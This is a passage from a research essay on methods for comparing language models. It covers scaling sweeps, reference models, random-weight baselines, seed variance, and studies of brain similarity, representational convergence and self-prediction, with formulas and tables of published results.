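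It is also uncertain how spatial the direction is. Removing it from Qwen3-VL-8B hardly affected the model's ability to follow directions, and the selective damage came from questions about coloured objects. Removal also hurt performance on a task with no spatial content, keeping track of the colours of repainted objects. Accuracy fell from 100% to 79.3% with three colour changes and from 96% to 44% with twelve. In the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy in recalling colours and materials from a description fell from 100% to 29%. The claim that image-trained models use this direction in text-only reasoning held up in the comparison with random directions, but the claim that its role is specifically spatial holds only in part.

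### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the studies tested different things. Wu and colleagues used mazes and maps, while Chlapanis and colleagues averaged ratings of everything from colour to morality. Images could easily help a model with mazes without improving its grasp of what "justice" means. Model size also matters. In Wu and colleagues' study, training on images made almost no difference to the two smallest models.

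How images are added to training may also matter. Wu and colleagues mixed them with text from the start, without reducing the amount of text. Developers more often attach a vision network to a finished language model and continue training, which can change the language model in ways unrelated to concepts. If the vision version of Qwen3 lost some language ability this way, its ratings would get worse even if it had learned something from the images.

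Within a single experiment, the answer can also depend on what is held fixed. With the amount of text fixed, Wu and colleagues found no loss in average text performance. But they also estimated that a model trained on three image-related tokens for every ten text tokens needs about 17% more total compute than a text-only model to predict text equally well. At equal compute, the image-trained model would therefore be somewhat worse at predicting text, and a comparison of overall scores would show a visual benefit only if it outweighed that loss.

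## Do the effects of training hold up across model sizes?

Training on images made almost no difference to Wu and colleagues' two smallest models, but a clear difference at 3 billion parameters. A researcher with one small pair would have reported no effect, and one with a single large pair couldn't have known that the effect depends on size. A scaling sweep shows whether the gap between two methods stays constant, grows or shrinks. As a regression:

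feature score = a + b × log(size) + c × method + d × method × log(size)

If we measure size relative to the smallest model, *c* is the gap at that size and *d* is how much the gap changes as models grow. When *d* is zero, *c* ÷ *b* gives the change in size that would produce the same gap. For example, if *b* is the effect of making a model ten times larger and *c* is half of *b*, the method moves the feature about as far as tripling the model's size would.

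The conversion is useful because it raises the possibility that the method only gives a model what a larger one would have anyway. A sweep across model sizes can't settle this alone. It rules out size as a confounder, but at each size the model trained with the method may still be more capable than the one trained without it. The regression on 77 open models also adjusted for size, but it estimated a single effect of instruction tuning, so it couldn't show whether that effect changes as models grow.

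### Instruction tuning and brain activity

Neuroscientists compare language models with recordings of people's brain activity, mostly from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow. In *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023) asked whether post-training brings models closer to these recordings. They tested 8 base models and 17 instruction-tuned versions from Google's T5 and Meta's LLaMA families, ranging from 77 million to 33 billion parameters.

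The brain recordings came from three earlier datasets in which small groups of people read or listened to English sentences and stories. Aw and colleagues ran the same texts through each model. For each layer, they fitted a linear regression that predicts activity in the brain's language areas from the model's activations, then tested it on recordings left out of the fitting. A model's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity at its best layer.

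Instruction tuning raised this score by 6.2% on average, and by 3.8% to 8.0% on individual datasets. To find out why, the researchers trained one copy of LLaMA-7B on 52,000 instruction examples and another on the same examples with the instructions removed. Both copies became more brain-like during training, but the one trained with instructions improved more. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from the extra text and part from learning to follow instructions.

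Size mattered far more. Scores correlated at 0.95 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so size accounts for about 90% of the variation between models. Scores also correlated at 0.81 with MMLU, the test of general knowledge, and Aw and colleagues conclude that world knowledge is a key factor. But for both correlations to be this high in the same set of models, size and MMLU must also correlate with each other at 0.59 or more, so the apparent effect of world knowledge may just be an effect of size.

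The gain from tuning was also uneven. At 13 billion parameters, the score rose 4%, from 0.220 for LLaMA to 0.229 for Vicuna, a version tuned on conversations. At 33 billion, it rose 2%, from 0.227 to 0.232. Some of the larger models gained little or nothing. Aw and colleagues suggest that these models were already near the noise ceiling, the highest score possible given the noise in the brain recordings. If so, the gain shrinks because of the recordings rather than the models. However, some models scored above the estimated ceiling, so the estimate is doubtful.

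### Does alignment training matter more than size?

Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, reached a stronger conclusion, that alignment training affects brain similarity more than size does. (*Safetywashing* is by a different group.) They tested 9 base models and 14 tuned versions, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

The study used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which measures how much a model's activations differ between each pair of sentences, does the same for a person's brain activity, and correlates the two sets of differences. The activations came from the model's final layer, averaged over all the words in a sentence, and the brain recordings came from five people.

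At the final layer, 13 of the 14 tuned models scored higher than their base models. The average gain, calculated from the published scores, is about 7%, close to the 6% that Aw and colleagues found. This is not independent confirmation, because the five people were participants in one of the three datasets that Aw and colleagues had used, and the two studies share several models.

Llama 2 is the most useful family for a sweep, because Meta released base and chat versions at three sizes:

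| Size | Final layer: base | Final layer: chat | Gap | Middle layer: base | Middle layer: chat | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.2207 | 0.2410 | 0.0203 | 0.2278 | 0.2663 | 0.0385 |
| 13 billion | 0.2340 | 0.2694 | 0.0354 | 0.2642 | 0.2774 | 0.0132 |
| 70 billion | 0.2568 | 0.2762 | 0.0194 | 0.2776 | 0.3188 | 0.0412 |

Across model sizes, the gap is largest at 13 billion parameters in the final layer but smallest at 13 billion in the middle layer. With only five participants and standard deviations of 0.012 to 0.017, these differences are probably noise around a fairly constant gap. The results show no sign of the shrinking gap that Aw and colleagues saw.

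The claim that alignment training matters more than size depends on one comparison in this table. At the final layer, the 13-billion-parameter chat model scored higher than the 70-billion-parameter base model (0.2694 to 0.2568). The two tied at the middle layer, and the chat model scored slightly lower at the final layer on Ren and colleagues' alternative measure, a Spearman correlation (0.1831 to 0.1857). In the Llama 3 family, the large base model scored higher than the small tuned one at both layers. The claim failed, and it was never well defined, because any method can look more important than size if the difference in size is small enough.

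The chat version of the smallest Llama 2 scored about as high on brain similarity as a base model with 22 billion parameters would, roughly three times its size, judging by a line between the two larger base models. Brain similarity also rose during the pretraining of Amber, an open model with public checkpoints, along with scores on MMLU and a test of commonsense reasoning. We would expect these results if tuning raised brain similarity by making models more capable. Neither study compares base and tuned models of equal capability, so neither tests whether tuning affects brain similarity directly.

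### The study that found no effect of tuning

In *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing in the human brain*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that larger models were more brain-like and that instruction tuning made no difference to this. Fifty native English speakers read five science articles in a scanner, one sentence at a time, while a camera tracked their eyes.

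Gao and colleagues used attention patterns, the weights that show how much each attention head draws on each earlier word, rather than the models' activations. Readers also look back at earlier words, so the researchers counted how often each reader's eyes jumped back from one word to another. This gave 7,388 word pairs across 148 sentences. For each layer, a regression predicted these counts from the attention weights, with one predictor per head. For the brain scans, they added up the signal at the moments when a reader's eyes made each jump and predicted the total in the same way.

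This method is unusual because people don't always read words in order. One participant read "Could humans live on Mars some day" in the order "humans humans Could humans on Mars on some some day". A model given the words in that order would produce meaningless activations, and activations from the correct order wouldn't match the timing of the scan.

The models' fit to both eye movements and brain activity improved with size, from GPT-2 to the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, though the difference in fit to brain activity between the 13- and 30-billion-parameter models was borderline (p = 0.051). Tuned models did no better than base models of the same size on either measure.

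The sweep provides much stronger evidence about size than about tuning. The study includes the base models of only four tuned models: Alpaca and Vicuna, each at 7 and 13 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues also tested tuned versions of Gemma and Mistral, but they compared them with LLaMA 7B, which had different pretraining and far less of it, so those comparisons provide very little evidence about tuning.

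A second dataset, of people listening to a Chinese audiobook, extends the comparison to Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Tuning again made no difference to how well attention patterns predicted brain activity. Participants also answered comprehension questions in the scanner, and for these Gao and colleagues used the models' predicted answers. The tuned model did slightly worse than the base model at 8 billion parameters (0.211 against 0.219) and better at 70 billion (0.259 against 0.243), although no brain region showed a significant difference between the two larger models. Testing only one size would have missed this change in the direction of the difference.

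Much of the conflict with Aw and colleagues' results probably comes from the choice of measure. Gao and colleagues found that tuning hardly changed attention patterns in three of their four model pairs. If tuning leaves the attention weights nearly the same, they can't predict brain activity much better or worse than before. Activations also depend on what information the attention heads move and how the rest of each layer processes it, and tuning can change those without changing the attention weights.

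The choice of models explains some of the remaining difference between the two studies. All four matched pairs in Gao and colleagues' reading experiment came from LLaMA, the family in which Aw and colleagues saw little gain. The two groups also agree about behaviour. When Aw and colleagues tested whether people read more slowly at words that surprised a model, half of the tuned models matched people's reading times no better than their base models did.

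The audiobook could have settled the matter, because listeners hear words in order and the usual comparison of activations with brain activity would have worked. Gao and colleagues used only attention patterns there, for consistency. The claim that instruction tuning makes a model's internals more like brain activity is now more modest. Activations still show a total effect of a few percent, and nobody has detected an effect in attention patterns.

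### What the peer reviewers changed

The journal published the reviewers' reports and the researchers' replies as a *Peer Review File* (2025). The first draft had a serious flaw in its evidence about size. Larger models have more attention heads, from 32 in the smallest LLaMA to 64 in the largest, so their regressions had more predictors. A regression that fits and tests on the same data gets a better score with every added predictor, even a meaningless one. With 7,388 data points, the expected share of variance explained by chance is

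number of heads ÷ 7,388

or about 0.4% for 32 heads and 0.9% for 64. That is a small amount in most settings, but brain scans are so noisy that real effects may be no larger.

One reviewer, the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, used random numbers to demonstrate the problem. The researchers had tried to correct for it by subtracting the scores of untrained models of the same size. Nastase objected that the scores of random models also vary more as the number of predictors grows, so the subtraction could itself produce larger differences for larger models. He was also troubled by the brain maps, which centred on a region that reading studies wouldn't normally highlight.

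Gao and colleagues then reprocessed the scans and repeated the analysis with ten-fold cross-validation, fitting each regression on 133 sentences and testing it on the other 15. Larger models still predicted brain activity better, and the effect now appeared in both hemispheres and in more plausible regions. The published methods describe held-out testing only for the scans, so the result for eye movements is less secure.

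*Larger language models better align with the reading brain* (Nastase, 2025), a commentary on the finished study, also reports that other researchers saw the same effect of size after reducing larger models' activations to the same number of dimensions as those of smaller models.

Another reviewer raised a problem that cross-validation doesn't solve. Each model's score came from its best layer, and the largest LLaMA has 80 layers while the smallest has 32, so the largest had more chances to score well by chance. Studies that compare models with one another have the same problem, and it affected a much better-known claim in that research.

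### Do capable models come to represent the world alike?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network learned from text and another from images. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If it is right, the differences that training methods produce in these representations should fade as models grow.

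The main evidence was that better-performing language models were more similar to vision models. Gröger and colleagues showed that two properties of larger models raise similarity scores even when the models have nothing in common.

One is width. Suppose two networks produce unrelated random activations, spread evenly in all directions. If *r* is the width divided by the number of inputs, then CKA comes out at roughly

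chance level of CKA ≈ r ÷ (1 + r)

With 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 0.50 for networks of width 1,024 and 0.89 for networks of width 8,192. Real activations are less evenly spread, so their chance level is lower, but it still rises with width. Width doesn't affect the chance level of nearest-neighbour scores.

Depth is the other problem. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models produce more scores to pick from, so the highest one rises by chance.

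Gröger and colleagues correct for both at once with a permutation test:

1. Run both models on the same inputs, such as 1,024 images for the vision model and their captions for the language model. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the highest score.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images. Use the same shuffle for every layer, recompute all the similarities and again keep the highest.
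3. Repeat the shuffle many times (200 in the tests on artificial data). The results show how high the score gets when the inputs have no real correspondence.
4. Find the threshold that only about 5% of these scores exceed, counting the original score among them.
5. Rescale the original score so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect similarity stays at 1. Anything below the threshold also becomes 0.

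calibrated score = (original score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

For example, a small model might have a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, which gives a calibrated score of 0.20. A wider and deeper model might have a raw score of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.65, which gives a calibrated score of 0.14. Calibration would then reverse the apparent trend, so that similarity falls with model size instead of rising.

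The shuffled procedure has to include taking the highest score. When Gröger and colleagues calibrated each pair of layers separately and took the highest score afterwards, deeper models still got inflated scores. With the full procedure, unrelated artificial data scored zero at every width and depth, and the test still detected real similarity when they added some.

They then repeated Huh and colleagues' experiment on 204 pairs of language and vision models. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity tracked the language model's capability:

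| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Overall pattern of similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape, after rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which inputs are closest to each input | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | CKA restricted to near neighbours | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

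Two other global measures also lost their trend, but a third neighbour-based measure kept it. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern with videos instead of images, although neighbour agreement rose only for the larger video models. They conclude that global convergence largely disappears. A correlation of 0.45 is still some way from zero, so a weaker trend may remain.

The correction matters a great deal in a sweep across model sizes. The CKA between models trained by two methods could rise with size merely because the models get wider, which would make the methods appear to converge. The correction matters less when comparing a base model with its tuned version, because the two have the same width and depth and so nearly the same chance level.

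It also applies to the brain studies, which pick the best layer or use RSA, a measure based on all pairwise differences. Picking the best layer probably causes modest inflation. Gröger and colleagues show that the upper limit on this inflation grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 32 layers to 80 raises the limit by only about 12%.

### Agreement about neighbours or about distances?

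Gröger and colleagues describe what remains as convergence on local neighbourhoods. You, Jang and colleagues objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026) that this mixes up two distinctions. Nearest-neighbour scores are local and compare only which inputs are related, ignoring exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. If the trend survives under one measure but not the other, either difference could be the reason.

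They therefore built a global measure that ignores the exact distances between inputs. For each model, it starts with every input separate, then repeatedly adds the shortest link that joins two separate groups until everything is connected. The result is a minimum spanning tree, which has *n* − 1 links for *n* inputs. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. For 1,024 inputs, shuffled trees would share about 0.2% of their links.

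After the same calibration, You and colleagues found that agreement on these links generally rises with capability, as agreement on neighbours does. This suggests that convergence isn't purely local. However, a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. Agreement on the tree could therefore rise even if agreement on the longer links did not.

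They also made versions of both measures that give a shared link full credit only if the two models agree about its length:

credit for a shared link = exp(−|log(length in model 1) − log(length in model 2)| ÷ τ)

The lengths are relative to the typical large distance in each model, and a smaller τ is stricter. As You and colleagues reduced τ from 1 to 0.01 and then 0.0001, similarity fell and its trend with capability flattened for both local and global links. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

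The stricter settings, though, require lengths to match almost exactly. If two models' lengths differ by 10%, the link gets 91% of the credit at τ = 1 and less than 0.01% at τ = 0.01. Almost any pair of separately trained networks would score close to zero at the strictest settings, so no trend could show. CKA and Procrustes distance don't require such an exact match, and they also lost most of their trend, which is better evidence about distances.

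The evidence now supports only a narrower version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Larger and more capable models group inputs more similarly, whatever they were trained on, but the evidence that their whole geometry converges is weak. A reported difference between training methods in which concepts a model groups together therefore needs testing in large models, where it is most likely to have faded. None of these studies compares two training methods at each size, so whether such differences fade is untested.

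### Truth probes at two sizes

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* tests truth probes across model sizes and numbers of labelled examples. The probes improved with post-training in both the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, at every number of labels.

The sweep over labels rules out the possibility that post-training only makes truth easier to find with few examples, which a single comparison would leave open. If that were the case, the base model would have caught up once the probe had enough examples, but it didn't, even with a million labels. At both model sizes, the total effect of post-training was to make truth easier to read from the model's activations.

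Two sizes are too few to tell a constant gap from a slowly shrinking one. The larger base model also had a lower error rate than the smaller one, so post-training may give a model only what a somewhat larger base model would already have. The direct effect of post-training, apart from capability, is still untested. Comparing more sizes wouldn't settle the question without base models that match the post-trained ones in capability.

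## Which model should serve as the reference?

Researchers rarely have a base model as capable as the post-trained model they are studying, so they compare it with whatever is available. That choice can decide how large an effect looks. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe its own features in words, such as "city names" for a direction that is active on Tokyo and Paris. They also trained other models to describe the same features. A language model then scored each description from 0 to 100 by how well it matched an existing one. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 on its own features, and its advantage depends on the comparison:

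| Reference | Score | Llama-3.1-8B's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 40.1 | 36.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with its activations aligned first | 74.1 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | −0.9 |

Almost any trained model looks special next to a reference model that never learned the task. Base models often serve as such a reference, as in the study of whether Llama 3 8B recognizes its own writing.

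### Setting a weak model against stronger ones

In a weakest-reference comparison, a term with no settled use, researchers compare the weakest model trained with a method to stronger models trained without it. If only the weak model has the feature being studied, greater capability can't explain the result, as long as the feature doesn't become less pronounced in more capable models. Researchers only need to know which model is more capable, so this design avoids most of the problems of noisy capability scores.

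A negative result is much less conclusive. The weak model may be too weak to show the feature at all, as models with 2 billion parameters seem to be for the entropy effect in Llama. The method may also have a real effect that is smaller than the effect of capability. Brain similarity in Llama 2 fails the test for this reason. Tuning raised the score at every size, but the smallest chat model still scored below the largest base model.

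### Can a model predict itself better than a stronger model can?

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) defines introspection using a stronger model as the reference. Under this definition, a model introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the same training data and the same question, does not.

They gave a model ordinary prompts and recorded simple properties of its answers, such as the second character or whether a number was even. They then fine-tuned the model on 30,000 examples to predict these properties when asked how it would respond to a prompt. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They also trained a second model to predict the first model's answers, using the same number and mix of examples. Both models then made predictions about the first model on six datasets that neither had trained on.

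Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. That second result alone would be weaker evidence, because GPT-4o's greater capability could explain it.

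Llama learned to predict itself better than a more capable model could predict it, but GPT-3.5, the weakest model in the study, had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself. The weakest-reference comparison therefore gives a tiny effect, though GPT-3.5 may have been too weak to show a larger one. Both results cover only simple properties. The models did badly when a prediction required working through a long answer, such as naming the main character of a story they would write.

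In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Where this changed its answers, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. The model had received no examples of predictions about its new behaviour, so it can't simply have memorized them.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its answer internally and then reads the property from that answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?*, a 2026 critique, accepts that this would give a model information outsiders lack, but points out that the model could do this without observing its own processing. Lindsey interprets the result in much the same way.

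### Similarity as another explanation

GPT-4o is more capable than Llama, but also very different from it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that Binder and colleagues did not control for this difference. A model is always most similar to itself, so it could predict itself best without any special access to its own workings.

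Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, including copies of Olmo 2 that differ only in their random seeds. For pairs of sentences, they measured which sentence each model considered more likely:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked each model which sentence was better English. For every pair of models A and B, they correlated A's answers with B's direct preferences, then looked for an effect of A and B being the same model:

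correlation = a + b × similarity of A and B + c × (1 if A is B, otherwise 0)

Similar models predicted each other better, but there was no sign of a positive *c*. A model's answers matched the direct preferences of a copy with a different seed about as well as they matched its own. A second experiment, on predicting words, gave the same result.

This doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, who trained their models to predict themselves. Even within one model, the correlations in the grammar experiment never exceeded 0.25, so there was little self-knowledge to detect. Song and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might give a positive result.

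Li and colleagues' scores also point to similarity. Llama-3-8B and the instruction-tuned Llama described Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as the model itself did. The 70-billion-parameter Llama needed an extra component to translate the smaller model's activations into its own format. Training that component in advance to align the two sets of activations raised the larger model's score from 63.9 to 74.1, so most of its disadvantage had little to do with self-knowledge. When the models described whole activations instead of single features, a larger gap remained on a different score (50.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 33.8 for the aligned 70-billion-parameter model), but Llama-3-8B again did about as well, with 49.3. A model's advantage in explaining its own features therefore held up against a more capable model, though alignment shrank it, but not against a close relative.

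Later studies of self-prediction disagree. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each model was trained on equal amounts of data about itself and the other, and neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage in self-prediction may be fragile, or may take more training to appear on such varied questions.

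*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers were more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. But the other models came from different families, so similarity could be the reason. In *Strangers to Themselves*, a 2026 study, Claude Sonnet 4 used records of other models' past behaviour to predict what they would do. Its predictions were better than the models' own, with an average correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.19. This is a negative result, but possibly against a stronger reference, since Claude may be better at using such records.

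None of these studies trained a close relative of Llama 70B on Binder and colleagues' tasks, so they leave untested whether self-prediction depends on anything beyond similarity.

### Untrained networks

The lowest possible reference is a network with the same architecture and random weights. Anything researchers find in both the random network and the trained one can't be evidence of learning.

Some similarity scores fail this test badly. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two scrambled copies of an image network by adding large random changes to its weights. In the first layer, the two copies had a CKA of 0.99, while the original network and a version fine-tuned on similar images scored only 0.95. Images that look alike tend to produce similar activations in the early layers of any network, so the same images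 come out as similar even in random networks.

Cui and colleagues subtract the part of each layer's similarities that the raw images predict:

adjusted similarities = similarities between activations − α × similarities between raw images

Here α is the value that gives the best fit. After this adjustment, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. Shuffling the inputs, as Gröger and colleagues do, wouldn't remove this problem, because the scrambled networks respond similarly to real images they both received. The adjustment works mainly in early layers. In the fourth of eight blocks, it separated all 50 pairs of trained networks from scrambled ones, but from the fifth block on it almost never did.

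Random networks can also predict brain activity surprisingly well. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used brain scans of eight people who had each seen the same 515 images several times. They identified the patterns of activity in the visual cortex that recurred when a person saw an image again, then scored each vision model from 0 to 1 on how much of these patterns its predictions captured.

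In 29 comparisons, a trained network and a random one with the same architecture had nearly equal prediction accuracy, differing by an average of 0.0024. But the trained networks captured more of the recurring patterns, by an average of 0.149. This second difference was larger than 0.035 in 23 comparisons, and the trained network was ahead in 21 of them. Only a tenth of similarly matched pairs of human brains differed by more than 0.035. The same few architectures and people appear repeatedly, so these are far from 29 independent tests. Still, two models with the same brain score can capture different things, and the studies that found no effect of instruction tuning on a brain score could have missed such a difference.

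Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem. Researchers often judge an autoencoder's features by asking a language model to describe when each feature is active, then testing whether the description identifies the words that activate it in new text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. Features from the trained and random models often scored similarly, especially for the larger models. A description that fits a feature well is therefore poor evidence that the model learned the feature.

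The features themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

entropy = −sum over tokens of (share of activity × log₂ of that share)

A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later features represent more abstract ideas, but generally stayed low in random models. Random models probably pass on patterns already in the text, such as which word is present.

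*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model as it was and randomized parts of the autoencoder. Descriptions of the autoencoder's features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one, and editing the model through its features worked about as well (0.73 and 0.72). In one version, the feature directions could change during training as long as their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at or above 0.8, which leaves some room for learning. Even so, claims about what training added to a model need a comparison with a random version of the model and, ideally, a random version of the tool.

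### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A more distant reference can also make an effect look smaller. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as documents containing false facts about baking. For each model, they averaged the change in activations on the first five tokens of unrelated web text. Adding this average to the model's activations made the model write text like its fine-tuning data.

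A GPT-5 agent had to use such clues to work out what each model's fine-tuning was about. With the clues and five test prompts, it got at least the general topic right for 91% of the models. Without the clues, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. Since these traces reveal the subject of the training data, general capability can't explain them.

The reference in these tests was the chat model from which fine-tuning had started. Minder and colleagues then used the original base model instead, for five sets of false facts in each of two models. The difference in activations now had two parts:

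fine-tuned − base = (fine-tuned − chat) + (chat − base)

The second part contains all of the ordinary post-training, which could easily have hidden the first. Changing the reference did make the traces less pronounced, but the agent's grades did not differ significantly, so the claim that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces still held. With so few models, a modest drop in the grades could have gone unnoticed.

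The traces don't seem typical of post-training. Ordinary chat tuning left few or none, and mixing unrelated text into the narrow data greatly reduced them. When the mix contained equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. In one Llama model, adding a tenth as much unrelated text as narrow data was enough to remove the traces, but that model also learned the false facts less well.

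### Choosing a reference

A reference should lack whatever the claim gives credit to, and it should be at least as good as the trained model in every other respect that could produce the feature. The right choice therefore depends on the claim:

| Claim | Reference |
|---|---|
| The model learned the feature in training | The same architecture with random weights |
| A training stage changed the feature | The checkpoint from just before that stage |
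| The method has an effect beyond capability | An equally capable or stronger model trained without the method |
| The model has special access to itself | A close relative, such as a copy with a different seed |
| The traces of fine-tuning are detectable in practice | The earlier model that an auditor would actually have |

If the only available reference is weaker, researchers can report that the two models differ, but they can't attribute the difference to the method.

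## How much do two runs of the same recipe differ?

Even with a good reference, a difference between two models can be due to chance, because running the same recipe twice produces different models. The random choices in training depend on a seed, the number that starts the random number generator. If models trained with the same recipe but different seeds differ as much as models trained with different methods, the comparison gives no evidence that the method matters.

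Random seeds affect both training and measurement. The pretraining seed sets the initial weights and the order of the text. The post-training seed sets the order of the examples and, in reinforcement learning, which answers the model samples. Feature dictionaries and some probes, which are used to measure the model, also start from random values set by their own seeds.

Testing more prompts doesn't remove the chance differences between runs. Suppose each method has *n* runs and each run gets *m* prompts:

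variance of the difference = 2 × [variance between runs ÷ n + variance between prompts ÷ (n × m)]

Suppose a feature score has a standard deviation of 3 points between runs and 20 points between prompts. With one run per method and 100 prompts, the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of 5.1 points. Increasing the number of prompts to 10,000 lowers it to 4.3. Using four runs per method, with 100 prompts per run, lowers it to 2.5 and takes 4% as many answers as the 10,000-prompt design. Extra prompts give a more precise measurement of the models in the study, but a claim about a method also covers the models it would produce in future runs.

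### Fifty runs of Pythia

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family of language models to measure the effect of the pretraining seed. This gave ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each new seed changed both the initial weights and the order of the data, so the study can't separate their effects.

Most results were stable. Models of the same size reached similar benchmark accuracy, and probes recovered about the same amount of information from them on grammar, names, sentiment and topic. Learning also followed a similar timetable, with most scores starting to rise around step 1,000 of 143,000. The probe curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between sizes. But these measures track how much information a probe finds and how quickly the representation changes during training, so they don't show that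 two runs represent a concept along the same direction.

Individual answers were much less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance and 1 for identical answers:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two models of the same size trained from different seeds typically ended at a κ of about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, they would give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Two runs can therefore have nearly the same average accuracy while getting different questions right, and a finding about a few hand-picked prompts is more likely to depend on the seed than a finding about an average.

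Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, were clear outliers. Each run's final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size on at least one task, and they were the only runs with spikes in training loss. Statistics of their weights departed from the usual pattern long before their benchmark scores fell. These statistics aren't much use as an early warning, though, because predicting a run's final performance required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

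Both outliers were among the ten runs at the largest size. If a fifth of runs went wrong like this, a comparison of two methods with one run each would include at least one bad run 36% of the time. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, but a researcher with one run per method could not detect the problem at all.

### Equal loss, different fine-tuning

Models from two pretraining runs can also look alike until someone fine-tunes them. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small networks that differed only in their seeds. The networks learned distances and other geometric relations among 5,175 cities, which appeared in the data only as code names. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities that were either all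 in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the test examples mixed the two groups.

The pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the mixed groups ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 networks reached 30%. Choosing networks by loss hardly helped, since just 2 of the 27 with the lowest loss reached 30%.

The fine-tuning seed usually mattered far less. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained networks with 14 seeds each, results varied much only for networks of middling quality. They also combined the initial weights of some runs with the data order of others. Reusing either the weights or the data order of a good run did not reliably produce another good run, so a run's success depended on the combination of the two.

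The difference between lucky and unlucky runs was in their activations. Training two poor networks to copy a good network's activations, and continuing to do so during fine-tuning, raised their accuracy on the mixed groups to 28% and 27%. Training them to copy its outputs left accuracy at about 7%, even though their outputs became more like the good network's. The seed alone can therefore produce two models that perform alike but differ inside, which is the pattern researchers look for in matched pairs. Copying activations also helped in Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, so the effect isn't limited to artificial data.

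Studies that rerun only post-training don't measure how much the result would change with another pretraining seed, which was the larger source of variation in this experiment. Five post-training runs from one base model, for example, show only how reliably the method works on that base model.

### Can a similarity measure tell a real change from a new seed?

Researchers who compare whole representations need a measure that responds to important changes but not to trivial ones. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested measures for this in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. In their test, a measure counts as detecting a change only if it scores the change as larger than the typical distance between two networks trained with different seeds.

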